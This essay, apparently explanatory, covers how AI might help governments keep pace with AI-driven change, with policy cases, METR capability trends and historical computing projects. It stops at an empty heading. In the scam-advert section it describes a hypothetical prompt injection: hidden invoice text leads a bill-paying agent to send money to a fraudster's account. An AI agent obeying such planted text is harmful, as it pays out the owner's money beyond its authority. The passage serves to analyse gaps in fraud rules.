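# Using AI to help governments keep pace with AI-driven change

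## What would it mean for a government to keep pace with AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) may change science, business and crime faster than governments can study the changes, choose a response and carry it out. Some researchers and officials propose using AI to help governments keep up. It could advise ministers, apply the law, monitor companies for breaches, forecast problems or, in the most ambitious proposals, do much of the work of a public agency. Governments have used computers for decades, but these proposals depend on a newer kind of system and on how quickly it is improving.

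### The technology and its speed

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Today's are mostly large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions and write prose and software. These models are improving quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that the best models of early 2023 barely beat random guessing on a test of doctoral-level science questions, and that two years later the best models outscored the experts. Prices have also fallen. A million tokens (the word fragments by which companies charge for AI text) cost $20 when GPT-3.5 came out in late 2022, but by early 2025 a million tokens from a better model cost about four cents.

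Most people first used these models as chatbots, which reply and then wait for the next message. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using software tools, with little human direction. An agent told to reorder office supplies can look for a supplier, compare prices and pay the bill.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that decades of technical progress could fit into a few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation focused on the arrival of advanced AI, judge a century of technical progress in a decade "more likely than not". Their main premise is that AI research effort is growing much faster than human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers it would take to contribute as much, and on the trends of early 2025 it was growing at least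 25-fold a year. They get that figure by multiplying a roughly tenfold yearly gain in the efficiency of models by a 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power available to run them. While AI does only a small share of the world's research, its growth has little effect on the total. Once AI contributes about as much as all human researchers do, its growth makes total research effort grow much faster, and technical progress speeds up as a result.

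Adding researchers does not increase discoveries proportionally, because researchers duplicate one another's work and make the easiest discoveries first. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a compressed century needs research effort to grow about 600-fold in ten years, which is close to doubling every year. In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, a ten-million-fold rise over the decade. The excess allows for slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment, which more thinking can do little to speed up. The decade would start soon after AI matches human research effort, which they expect within two decades and perhaps within a few years. They assume that nobody agrees to slow AI development. Their argument does not require AI to set off a runaway cycle of improving its own software, which they consider about as likely as not.

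Others expect slower change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think that AI will keep improving quickly but that people and organisations will set the pace at which society changes. For instance, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody redesigns them. Two of the three gave an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they class AI with electricity and the internet. They also have doubts about automated research. When Kapoor and colleagues tested whether frontier agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. By contrast, Weyl, Evans and White (2026), in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, report that the AI company Anthropic released internal data in June 2026 on models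 that had begun to help build their successors. Both findings can be true, since a model may speed up the well-defined parts of research long before it can run a project.

The two camps disagree about how much time governments have, but they agree that public institutions must change, and for much the same reason. People do not speed up along with their machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine living through the past century's technical change with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Official timetables add further delay. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because it has to publish notice of such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

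### Eight steps and one slow case

Most public action takes roughly eight steps. Officials have to notice a problem, analyse it, choose a response, get others to agree, write the rule, carry it out, enforce it and correct it when it goes wrong. To keep pace with AI, a government has to get through all of them while the rule still fits the problem. A government can sometimes act in an afternoon by issuing an order. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and Weyl and colleagues recount that the company disabled the models for every customer within hours.

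Scam adverts in the United Kingdom are a good example, partly because AI changed the problem while the government was still working on it. Fraudsters buy space on social media and search sites to promote fake investments or goods, often using a celebrity's name. The problem was easy to notice. The consumer website MoneySavingExpert had pressed for a law, and in March 2022 the government agreed to put scam adverts into its online safety bill (*Major win in MSE and Martin Lewis campaign to prevent scam ads*).

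Noticing the part that AI plays is harder. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, reported in November 2026 that 33% of adults had in the past year seen an investment promotion that they believed used AI. FCA (2026) does not count how many of these promotions really did. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary by Arzu Abbasova for the London security think tank RUSI, gives a 370% rise in 2025–26 in reports to the national fraud agency that named AI as an enabler. Both figures leave out the fakes that people did not recognise.

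The communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), did the analysis. It called for evidence, demanded information from companies and estimated that victims lose over £200 million a year to fraudulent adverts. It also concluded that generative AI, which produces text, images and video, had made the adverts much cheaper and easier to produce. It then chose nearly 40 measures and published them as a draft code on 10 July 2026. For example, platforms would have to check that people who open advertising accounts work for the firms they name, and test their own AI advert-making tools for weaknesses that criminals could exploit. Ofcom left one large choice, how platforms should use software to detect fraudulent adverts, for a separate consultation.

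The rules needed agreement more than once. The Online Safety Act, which Parliament passed in October 2023, created the duty but left the detail to Ofcom. Ofcom took comments on its draft until 2 October 2026. A Treasury minister backed the proposals on 1 December, according to Anadolu Agency's *UK backs tougher rules to make tech firms tackle online financial scams*. Ofcom plans to publish its final decisions by mid-2027, and Parliament still has to approve the finished code. Some of the delay had little to do with the subject. MoneySavingExpert complained in 2024 that the work had slipped by a year, partly because of a general election.

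After that, the platforms must carry out the measures, and Ofcom can fine those that don't up to £18 million or 10% of their global revenue, whichever is greater. The process will have taken about five years from the government's decision to legislate to the final text. In the first three years, the price of machine-written text fell by a factor of 500.

The last step, correction, will soon be needed. Ofcom expects fraudsters to answer each new defence with a countermeasure, and Abbasova describes a hypothetical fraud that British payment rules don't clearly cover. A small business lets an AI agent settle invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, a trick known as prompt injection, and the agent pays. The bank can argue that the owner authorised the payment by giving the agent permission to pay bills, in which case the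 rules on unauthorised payments give no refund. A second set of rules, in force since October 2024, reimburses people whom a fraudster has deceived into paying. But those rules define the fraud as the deception of "a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived a piece of software. The rules with this gap were only two years old when Abbasova wrote.

### Where AI might help

Proposals for using AI in government come in six broad kinds, and each serves some steps better than others.

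Forecasting helps governments notice change. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a tool that would answer questions about the future with probabilities as good as those of superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting contests. In 2022, for example, Ofcom would have benefited from a forecast of when AI would make scam adverts cheap to produce. Another tool would set out the likely consequences of each course of action, to help governments choose. Cruder versions are already in use. Most of the 167 practitioners surveyed for the OECD's *AI in strategic foresight* use AI to scan for early signs of change, though the sample includes people from business and universities as well as officials, and the public sector has less consistent access to the tools.

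AI advisers help with analysis and choice by summarising evidence, comparing options and drafting briefings. Britain has one for ministerial paperwork, called Redbox. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) cites 2024 Cabinet Office figures showing that 37% of UK government departments were actively using AI and another 37% were piloting or planning it, though not necessarily for policy work. Researchers are also building more specialised tools. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) combines criteria based on expert judgement with software that can read large collections of documents, so that analysts can compare many proposed AI rules on the same terms. It responds to a weakness in textbook policy analysis, which assumes a well-defined problem with stable causes, an assumption that fails for AI because it changes too fast.

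Simulation lets officials try out a rule before they adopt it. The model may be a digital twin, which is meant to behave like a particular person, population or system, or a looser set of simulated actors. *GPS-Bench* (2026) simulated companies, citizens and a government reacting to a proposed AI rule to estimate whether the rule would pass and whether it would work. In these runs, rules against harms that people already feel, such as scams and deepfakes, passed more easily and did more good. On medical AI, the simulation scored a costly approval process lower than experts did. *GPS-Bench* recommends using the simulation to explore scenarios and warns against treating the results as predictions.

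Machine-readable law, or rules as code, means publishing an official version of a law or rule that a computer can execute. It helps with both writing rules and applying them. For example, one of Ofcom's draft measures would require anyone who advertises banking or investment services to have the legal right to do so, for instance by registering with the Financial Conduct Authority. A computer could check that against a register instantly. Another measure calls for "robust" security on advertising accounts, and it is much less clear how a computer should apply that word.

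Automated supervision helps governments enforce rules, and it can also help them notice and correct problems. Financial regulators call their version suptech (supervisory technology), which is software that collects and analyses data on the firms they oversee. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) imagines the US Securities and Exchange Commission scanning markets for early signs of manipulation, and the office that enforces US export controls automatically monitoring compliance.

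The most ambitious proposal is to staff agencies with AI agents. These would mainly carry out decisions by handling cases, answering letters and running inspections, but an agency made up of AI agents could in principle take on every step from noticing to correction. Vaintrob mentions new functions built around AI, for example to sort out overlapping rules and offices.

Of the eight, agreement gets the least help from AI. Vaintrob suggests platforms that pool information from interested parties and look for possible compromises, and the same tools could check a draft law for conflicts with existing statutes. Nearly all the other proposed uses speed up reading, writing, calculating or checking. How much they speed up the whole process depends on the binding constraint, the step that limits its overall speed. For example, a regulator that finishes its analysis in a day may still wait a year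 for a vote.

### Advising and deciding

Each of these tools can either advise or decide. A program that flags a suspicious advertiser for an investigator is advising, while one that closes the advertiser's account on its own is deciding. A system with a human in the loop falls between the two, because a person must approve the machine's action before it takes effect.

The line between advising and deciding can be hard to keep in practice. An investigator with hundreds of flags to clear in a morning may approve them all. Psychologists use the term automation bias for this tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Advice can also do harm when a person makes the final choice. After the shoe brand Russell & Bromley closed its website in 2026, fraudsters put up copies, and ChatGPT included some of them in its answers to shoppers deciding where to buy. When an AI makes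 decisions itself, the government has to settle what it is allowed to decide. Abbasova separates authority to pay known suppliers at verified bank details from a wider freedom to choose whom to pay, and a ministry that hands work to an agent would have to draw the same distinction for licences, benefits or fines.

Two questions therefore apply to every proposal. Does it make government faster as a whole, or only shorten one step? And can officials and the public trust the system? Trust depends on whether the system is accurate, whether it pursues the aims its users gave it and who else might control it. The answers affect each other because the human checks that support trust take time. Vaintrob, who wants the US government to adopt AI sooner, also warns that hasty adoption could open the way to manipulation and unsafe systems. *The 30-Day problem*, by Enow, describes a January 2026 Pentagon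 directive that requires the department to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, thinks democracies can move faster without giving up their safeguards, and points out that slow procedures often reveal risks that a rushed launch would miss.

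## Why do some researchers want governments to adopt AI faster?

The adoption gap is the difference between how much governments and private firms use AI. In April 2025, Vaintrob argued that the US federal government had fallen behind business and would probably fall further behind. A government that falls behind might be unable to handle the dangers AI creates. The statistics on the gap were patchy even then, but the explanation of why governments lag is stronger.

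### How far behind?

AI jobs rose from 0.5% of private-sector job adverts in 2017 to 2% in 2023, while in the public sector they stayed at around 0.25%. In late 2024, Amazon's cloud business surveyed 839 people who choose technology for public agencies, schools, charities and hospitals. Only 12% said their organisation had adopted generative AI. Vaintrob compares this with a national survey in which more than 28% of American adults used generative AI for work. The comparison is loose because the first survey counts organisations and the second counts people, so an organisation that hasn't adopted generative AI could still have many staff who use it.

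The gap also varies within government. By August 2023 federal agencies had committed $675 million to AI contracts. The Department of Defense accounted for 82% of that, though it accounts for less than half of federal spending on information technology. The remaining 18% was split among all other agencies, including the civilian offices that might have to regulate AI.

The 12% and $675 million figures are too old to describe 2026. The contract figures stop five months after GPT-4 came out, and the survey predates the chatbot that the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies, announced for its staff in March 2025. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a 2026 agenda from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, describes a chief AI officer in every agency and a new scheme to recruit technologists in cohorts of 1,000. It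 still concludes that the government risks falling too far behind the private sector to do its job.

The causes of delay change more slowly than the figures. Agencies keep sensitive data in incompatible systems, and much of it isn't digital. Officials have little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose if it fails. Agencies also struggle to hire engineers and buy software. For example, the GSA reportedly wanted Cursor, an AI coding tool, but chose another product because Cursor's maker had no plans to seek the security approval that federal agencies require.

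### Reasons to hurry

Vaintrob's first reason concerns state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. AI could give officials more to understand and less time to understand it, while companies make larger decisions that regulators can't follow without better tools. Vaintrob compares this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when finance grew more complex and supervision didn't keep up. Capacity also takes time to build. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wanted a tool to help people navigate the main online portal of the General Services Administration (GSA). This seemingly small project would have required someone to map every database and describe its columns by hand, which could take years.

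Another reason is concern about shifts in political power. Firms and lobby groups that use AI well could gain money and influence while the public bodies that should check them fail to keep up. AI suppliers would have a further advantage, since a government without its own experts can't judge what it is buying. Microsoft holds about 85% of the market for office software in the US government, and has kept that position even though Chinese government hackers have repeatedly broken into its systems. Power could also shift within the state, because an agency that uses AI well can handle more work and gradually take on more responsibility, even if nobody plans it.

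Vaintrob also fears that governments that adopt AI slowly today will adopt it recklessly later. If a foreign state hacked a department, or an agency reacted too slowly to a terrorist attack, the president would demand immediate modernisation. By then there may be fewer suppliers, so the government would have less bargaining power. The models would be more capable and therefore more dangerous to install without testing, and the agencies would have no staff experienced in running them.

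### When a few months matter

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that even a small head start could make a difference because the order in which AI's abilities arrive matters. They are concerned with existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Suppose that AI will make it easy to design a dangerous virus in month 20, and that software able to catch such designs when someone orders the DNA will arrive in month 22. For two months, criminals could design these viruses with no software to catch their orders. Releasing the software three months earlier would close that gap. If the software were due in month 40, releasing it three months earlier would still leave a gap of 17 months. Small speed-ups therefore matter most when the threat and the defence are due at about the same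 time, and rapid progress may push many such dates close together.

Extra effort might speed up profitable tools by only weeks, because companies already compete to build them. Forethought expects larger gains, perhaps of years, for tools that few customers would pay for. A group can also speed up a useful tool on its own, whereas delaying a harmful one may need wide agreement.

The essay describes four levers. The first is data. To build AI that warns officials about bad decisions, for example, somebody could collect past mistakes to train it on or write a test of how well it spots them. The second is scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. Better scaffolding can make today's model useful sooner, even if the next model makes the work obsolete. The third is compute, or computing power. Once AI does much of the research, progress on a tool will depend on how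 much compute is assigned to it, so supporters can urge companies and governments to commit some in advance. The fourth is removing barriers that have little to do with AI, such as a confusing interface, weak privacy protection or an institution that isn't ready to use the tool.

The last lever may matter most for governments. A screening tool doesn't protect anyone until laboratories and regulators use it. In the example above, if an agency takes 18 months to approve and install the software, the three months its developers saved hardly matter. The ordering argument therefore supports faster adoption at least as strongly as it supports faster invention.

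### Does a fixed lag mean a growing gap?

Another reason Vaintrob expects the gap to widen is that if AI improves faster than linearly, a government that stays a fixed time behind will fall further behind in capability. Whether that is right depends on how one measures the difference in capability.

One measure is the time horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model is expected to complete half the time. If the time horizon doubles every T months, someone who is L months behind has a model with a horizon 2^(L/T) times shorter. With a doubling every four months and a lag of 18 months, the horizon is 2^4.5, or about 23, times shorter. Vaintrob doesn't estimate the real lag, so 18 months is only an illustration.

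Measured doubling times give a wide range of answers. METR (2026) published these in January, and the ratios follow from the formula:

| Models released | Doubling time | Ratio with an 18-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 7 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 18 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 73 |

Even the middle row is uncertain. METR's interval for that doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which gives a ratio from 35 down to 11.

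With steady doubling, the ratio is the same in 2026 as in 2030, because the formula doesn't depend on the date. The absolute difference, however, grows. Suppose the ratio is 18, and a firm's agent can manage an eight-hour task while the government's can manage one of about 26 minutes. One doubling later, the firm has 16 hours and the government has 53 minutes, so the difference has grown from about seven and a half hours to 15. Vaintrob's claim therefore holds for the difference in hours, but not for the ratio or for waiting time, since each new ability still reaches the government 18 months after it reaches the firm.

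The ratio grows only if progress accelerates or the lag gets longer. The main evidence of acceleration comes from one company. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers with access to internal data estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't check all the reasoning. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the sample includes other companies' models.

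METR's assessment used a different index, so these estimates assume that growth in the time horizon sped up by the same factor. Halving the 131-day doubling time would raise the 18-month ratio from 18 to about 330, while growth at 1.4 times the old speed would raise it to about 58. In both cases the ratio would rise for 18 months, until the government's models also came from the faster period, and then level off.

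For the ratio to keep growing, progress has to keep accelerating, which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers a reasonable default expectation. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Cotra calculates that to double overall progress, AI must already be making researchers perhaps ten times faster, because computing power also limits the pace and the easiest discoveries come first. Better models would then speed up the researchers further. But there are reasons to doubt this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects the acceleration to continue, but observes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks and grants that someone looking only at publicly released models could see one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace.

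Time horizons can't currently settle the matter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days on METR's data as of October 2026, almost the same as in January, which suggests steady growth. However, the data leave out several of the newest models, and METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable because its task set contains too few long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

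Governments have more control over how far they lag behind AI than over how fast it improves. A department that met the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for deploying new models would be behind by a factor of about 1.2, or 1.4 if AI progress became twice as fast. But the 30 days start only when a company releases a model. AI companies use their best models before the public can, and if they wait longer to release them, the government's lag grows even if officials meet the deadline. The ratios also exaggerate the practical loss. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear answers, and agents do worse on the messier work that makes up most of what a ministry does.

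### How haste could backfire

Vaintrob wants governments to adopt AI faster, but not regardless of the risks. Whoever builds or controls the government's AI could use it to steer public decisions, perhaps secretly. Agencies could also use unreliable AI where mistakes are very harmful, such as in military systems whose automatic responses could escalate a conflict. Other countries might see American adoption as a threat and hurry to match it. Government spending could also attract more investment into AI, leaving less time for safety research.

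Some readers who share Vaintrob's worries about AI thought the paper underrated such problems. They argued that a government that depends on AI will hesitate to restrict it, because restrictions would disrupt its own work. Vaintrob replied that a government without AI will regulate AI badly or leave the job to companies, and that a supplier has even more influence over a customer that has no experts and no other supplier. This is a good answer if adoption brings expertise and competing suppliers, but a department that simply buys subscriptions from one company becomes dependent on it without gaining expertise.

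The critics also doubted that incompetence is what holds back regulation. They thought California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier model safety, was competent enough, but the governor vetoed it. In their view, governments lack the will to regulate AI, and officials who have grown fond of their AI tools will have even less. Vaintrob thinks governments need both will and competence and aren't on track for competence. Another participant added that people often oppose AI regulation because they expect the government to botch it.

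The America First Policy Institute's agenda gives the critics some support. It proposes forecasting trends in AI partly so that the government can remove regulations before they cause shortages for AI companies. Better foresight would help governments deregulate as well as regulate.

Vaintrob concedes that steady adoption could also make officials less alert to danger, or make them want more automation than they can safely manage. This weakens the argument for starting early, which assumes that gradual adoption is safer than a late rush. One critic complained that the paper offered no evidence for that assumption. Vaintrob was confident of it and welcomed more analysis, but didn't supply any.

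### Two agendas

Vaintrob thinks that asking whether the government should go faster or slower is too crude, because no single policy sets the pace for every agency. The best measures serve both speed and safety, such as hiring technical staff, organizing data and letting agencies accept each other's product approvals. Safeguards should be few, easy to follow and able to hold up in a crisis, since overstretched agencies will drop burdensome ones when they need them most. Vaintrob cites research on rules that require staff to oversee government algorithms, which found that staff often couldn't do so and that the rules mainly made faulty systems look respectable.

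Some readers complained that it was hard to tell who was supposed to do all this. The America First Policy Institute is more specific about who should act. It wants Congress and the federal personnel office to loosen the rules on hiring and pay, because most federal salaries are capped at $195,200 while the median software engineer at an AI company earns over $500,000. It also wants Congress to let the Pentagon pay for AI from a single budget, because current rules fund research, purchase and maintenance separately, and modern software involves all three at once. For agencies that are delaying AI agents because they don't know how to run them securely, the institute proposes official guidance with stricter requirements for defence and intelligence than for routine office work.

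Computing power is also in short supply. In 2025 the US military command for the Middle East obtained 28 advanced AI chips for classified work, which its chief data officer called a huge amount by the standards of the department's classified networks. The institute wants secure data centres with the equivalent of at least 100,000 such chips, perhaps within 18 months. It also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models, to receive $50–100 million a year. The office has received $30 million in total since 2024 and has 20 to 30 full-time staff.

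Vaintrob and the institute agree on much of the list, but for different reasons. The institute wants to win a race against China and make agencies faster and "more lethal". Vaintrob lists a faster race among the dangers of adoption and advises against presenting AI as mainly a military technology.

Vaintrob also plans for failure. If the government's capacity collapses, others will need to do some of its work. Independent auditors could test AI models, institutions in countries such as Britain or the Netherlands could take on some of the governance, and researchers could work directly with AI companies on safety. If the government instead rushes to adopt AI in a crisis, teams of outside experts should be ready to join it at short notice, with protocols and tested tools prepared. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act already lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profit organisations.

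One reader doubted that preparing outside government would save much time. An agency would still have to approve a tool, buy it and train people to use it, and those steps are what make governments slow. The America First Policy Institute's proposed Tech Force Reserve might avoid part of the delay. Technologists would work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs, and pilot funding would cover security clearances, so at least the people would be ready before a crisis. But a reservist might advise an agency on AI while working for a company that sells it, and Vaintrob wants to limit AI companies' influence on the officials who buy and regulate their products.

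## What happened when earlier governments turned to computers for advice and control?

Governments had similar hopes for computers long before language models existed. In the 1960s and 1970s, officials in the United States, Chile and the Soviet Union tried to use computers and related mathematical methods to choose weapons, place fire engines and run factories. Researchers also began to write programs that encoded parts of the law. Most of the large projects fell short of their plans, and people still disagree about why. If they fell short because governments lacked analysis, AI could supply it cheaply. AI would help less if the obstacle was bad data or opposition from a rival ministry.

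### Programme budgets in Washington

RAND, a research organisation that began as a US Air Force project after the Second World War, developed a method called systems analysis. Its analysts compared the cost and effect of different ways of achieving a military aim, rather than judging one weapon at a time. When Robert McNamara became defence secretary in 1961, he brought RAND economists into the Pentagon, where they set up the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS).

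A programme budget groups spending by purpose, whereas an ordinary budget lists what a department buys, such as staff time, maintenance and supplies. The Pentagon put the Air Force's bombers and missiles under the same heading as the Navy's missile submarines because they all served to deter a nuclear attack. Analysts then estimated each option's costs over several years and compared the options at equal cost or for an equal result.

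Suppose a labour department runs two job-training schemes. Scheme A costs $10 million and 2,000 of its trainees find work, which comes to $5,000 a job. Scheme B costs $6 million and 1,500 of its trainees find work, or $4,000 a job. B looks like the one to expand, but if half of those 1,500 would have found jobs anyway, each extra job cost $8,000, and A may be the better buy. The accounts don't show how many trainees would have found jobs anyway, so the department can't tell from them alone which scheme is better, however good its computer.

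President Johnson endorsed the system for the whole federal government in August 1965. That October the Bureau of the Budget sent instructions to 22 agencies and urged another 17 to consider adopting it. The budget office dropped the requirement in 1971, although the Pentagon kept a version.

David Novick, who had developed programme budgeting at RAND, called recruiting and training analysts the largest single problem in *Program Analysis Revisited* (1971), and added that managers rarely asked for studies unless they were in a crisis. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky blamed the method itself. In a 1978 essay, which Acquisition Talk's *Has program budgeting failed the world over?* (2020) quotes at length, he argued that programme budgeting requires people to relate causes to consequences in every important area of policy, and that nobody can do this, alone or in a group.

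Wildavsky also thought that programme budgets made mistakes harder to correct. A department can trim its spending on supplies without giving up any goals. But when an organisation's money is tied to an objective, dropping the objective threatens the organisation, so it will resist. He wanted institutions in which errors are easy to see and reverse.

Novick had a stake in the method, but his explanation is the most encouraging one for supporters of AI, since a language model can do much of a junior analyst's work. AI could also help with Wildavsky's first objection, to the extent that the limit was human attention rather than missing evidence. Better analysis would not resolve his second objection, because it concerns what organisations want. The analysts outlasted the budget system. Radin's *The Evolution of the Policy Analysis Field* traces the policy analysis units at the top of US agencies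 back to PPBS.

### Fire companies in New York

In 1968 the New York City Fire Department and a new city branch of RAND began working together to deal with a steep rise in demand for fire services. They wanted to know how many fire companies the city needed, where to put them and how many to send to each alarm.

RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) describes one of the main tools. Its inputs are the area of a district (A), the number of companies stationed there (N), the number of alarms an hour (λ) and the total time that companies spend on each alarm (S). On average λS companies are busy, so N − λS are free. The average distance from a fire to the nearest free company is then roughly

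D = k√(A / (N − λS)),

where k depends on the street layout, and a further formula turns distance into time.

Because of the square root, closing a company appears to do little harm where companies are plentiful. If a district has 20 companies and five are busy, closing one reduces the number free from 15 to 14 and lengthens the average journey by only 3.5%. If 12 are busy, the same closure lengthens it by 7%.

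RAND's analysts looked for areas with "favorable response times", where the city could close a company and still respond as quickly as in other areas of the same hazard, according to a paper on the website of the UFOA, the union of New York City's fire officers. Old, crowded districts tended to have many firehouses close together, so they were natural candidates. In November 1972, according to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, the city disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others. In the districts with the most fires, it also began sending fewer companies at first to alarms that seemed less serious. RAND said the closures and moves were based partly on its travel-time analysis.

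Response time was a proxy for what the city cared about, lives and property. The team knew this, and *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) discusses the use of such internal measures as proxies. RAND later checked the proxy against 115,000 building fires from 1968 to 1970. *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (RAND, 1977) estimates that only 3–7% of fires were already serious when the alarm went out, so in most cases any serious damage came later, when a quick response might still have helped. But this study appeared five years after the first closures.

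The travel-time formula also assumes that closing a fire company doesn't change the number of alarms. But slower responses could let fires spread, residents could then move out, and the empty buildings could burn. In that case a closure would lead to more alarms, and the formula would understate the harm.

The epidemiologists Deborah and Rodrick Wallace obtained RAND's reports in 1973 and have campaigned against its recommendations ever since. Their *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017) argues that the advice of RAND and the federal housing department was largely to blame for the fires that destroyed much of the South Bronx in the 1970s. In the journal *Management Science*, *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* answered that the Wallaces were repeating old allegations and were not criticising the paper they claimed to be discussing. Decades later, Green and Kolesar,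 the second of whom had worked on the fire project, reviewed the field and counted emergency services among the successes of management science.

The timing partly supports the Wallaces, since most of the Bronx was still physically intact in 1971 and the worst destruction followed the closures. But the borough was already losing residents, and crime, drug use and empty flats were increasing. The fire department also gave the analysts faulty data. Six closures out of 375 can't account for so much destruction, although the city made more cuts later in the decade as its money ran out. The stronger, narrower criticism of RAND is that its model helped determine where the cuts fell and gave a city short of money a technical reason to make them.

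### Project Cybersyn

Salvador Allende, the socialist who became president of Chile in 1970, took control of the major mining firms and 68 other companies by the end of 1971. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) describes how the government divided managers' jobs equally among its coalition parties, regardless of candidates' ability, and how some workers refused to obey managers from a rival party. National economic statistics took about six months to arrive. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, CORFO, wrote to ask for help from Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, to managing companies.

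Beer modeled his theory, the viable system model, on the human nervous system. In a state enterprise, system 1 was the individual plants. System 2 passed information among them and up to system 3, the director of operations, who kept daily production going. System 4 planned for the future, and system 5, the chief executive, set the overall direction. The top two levels were to step in only when the lower ones had failed to solve a serious problem. Beer believed the same five levels recurred at every scale, from a single worker to a nation.

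The team could use only one mainframe computer. It also had 400 telex machines, which send typed messages over long distances, that an earlier government had bought but never installed. Each factory was to send in its figures once a day. Engineers visited the plants, picked about five variables for each, such as energy use or absence from work, and set a normal range for each variable.

A program called Cyberstride then compared each new figure with the plant's past figures. Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from a later book, explains that the software estimated whether an unusual figure was a passing anomaly, a lasting jump or the start of a trend. For example, if absence at a textile mill had stayed near 4% for months and reached 9% one day, the program might treat that as a passing anomaly. If it stayed at 9% for two more days, a lasting jump would become the better explanation,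 and the program would send a warning. The mill's manager would have a fixed time to deal with the problem before the program's staff told CORFO. Beer called the choice of that period "designing freedom", because it determined how far a factory could run itself.

There were two more parts. Officials would try out policies on CHECO, a simulation of the economy, and meet in an operations room with seven chairs in a circle, screens on the walls and large buttons instead of keyboards. Shalizi (2022), in notes also titled *Project Cybersyn*, goes through Medina's book to work out how much of this ever functioned:

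| Part | Purpose | State when the project ended in 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Telex network | Collect figures and carry messages | In regular use |
| Cyberstride | Warn of trouble early | Running, but its results came too late to help |
| CHECO | Test policies | Experimental |
| Operations room | Show current data to decision-makers | A prototype showing hand-drawn slides |

The telex network was useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike to halt the economy. The government received about 2,000 messages a day on where fuel and trucks were and which roads were open. One official credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks while 40,000 drivers were on strike. But the strike ended in a compromise that put three senior officers in Allende's cabinet, and Shalizi points out that the government used neither Cyberstride nor any cybernetic principle to survive it. Telegrams would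 have served the government just as well. The network did bring a lasting improvement afterwards, when CORFO used it to send the president a daily production report with figures only a few days old.

Factory managers had been promised time to fix a problem before others were told, but when Cyberstride detected one, the staff told the factory, the telex room and the project's director at the same time. Opposition critics called the whole system surveillance. Flores, who became economy minister after the strike, concluded that even a finished Cybersyn couldn't cope with runaway inflation, a lack of foreign credit and hoarding. During a second truck strike in August 1973, officials could use the network to see which roads were open, but they couldn't use it to stop attacks on the trucks. The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September, and the project ended with his government.

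Shalizi thinks a completed Cybersyn would have been an early version of what companies now call a dashboard. A dashboard is useful if managers report honestly, but managers who know that a bad figure will make their superiors intervene have a reason to adjust it. Cybersyn never became important enough to face this problem.

### Models of a city and of the world

CHECO relied on DYNAMO, software by Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Forrester's method, system dynamics, represents a system as quantities, such as housing, jobs and population, that rise and fall and affect one another. Unlike today's simulated populations, it does not represent individual people.

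In *Urban Dynamics* (1969), Forrester's model city got worse when the government built cheap housing, because the housing attracted more poor people than there were jobs for and used up land that businesses needed. Critics objected that the model left out the suburbs and rested more on Forrester's judgement than on data. Forrester's colleagues at MIT then built World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972). The book projected that population and industry would collapse in the 21st century if growth continued, and it sold millions of copies. Economists replied that rising prices and new technology would ease shortages, and a group at the University of Sussex found that fairly modest rates of technical progress could put off the collapse in the model. Neither model became a routine tool of government.

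### The Soviet network

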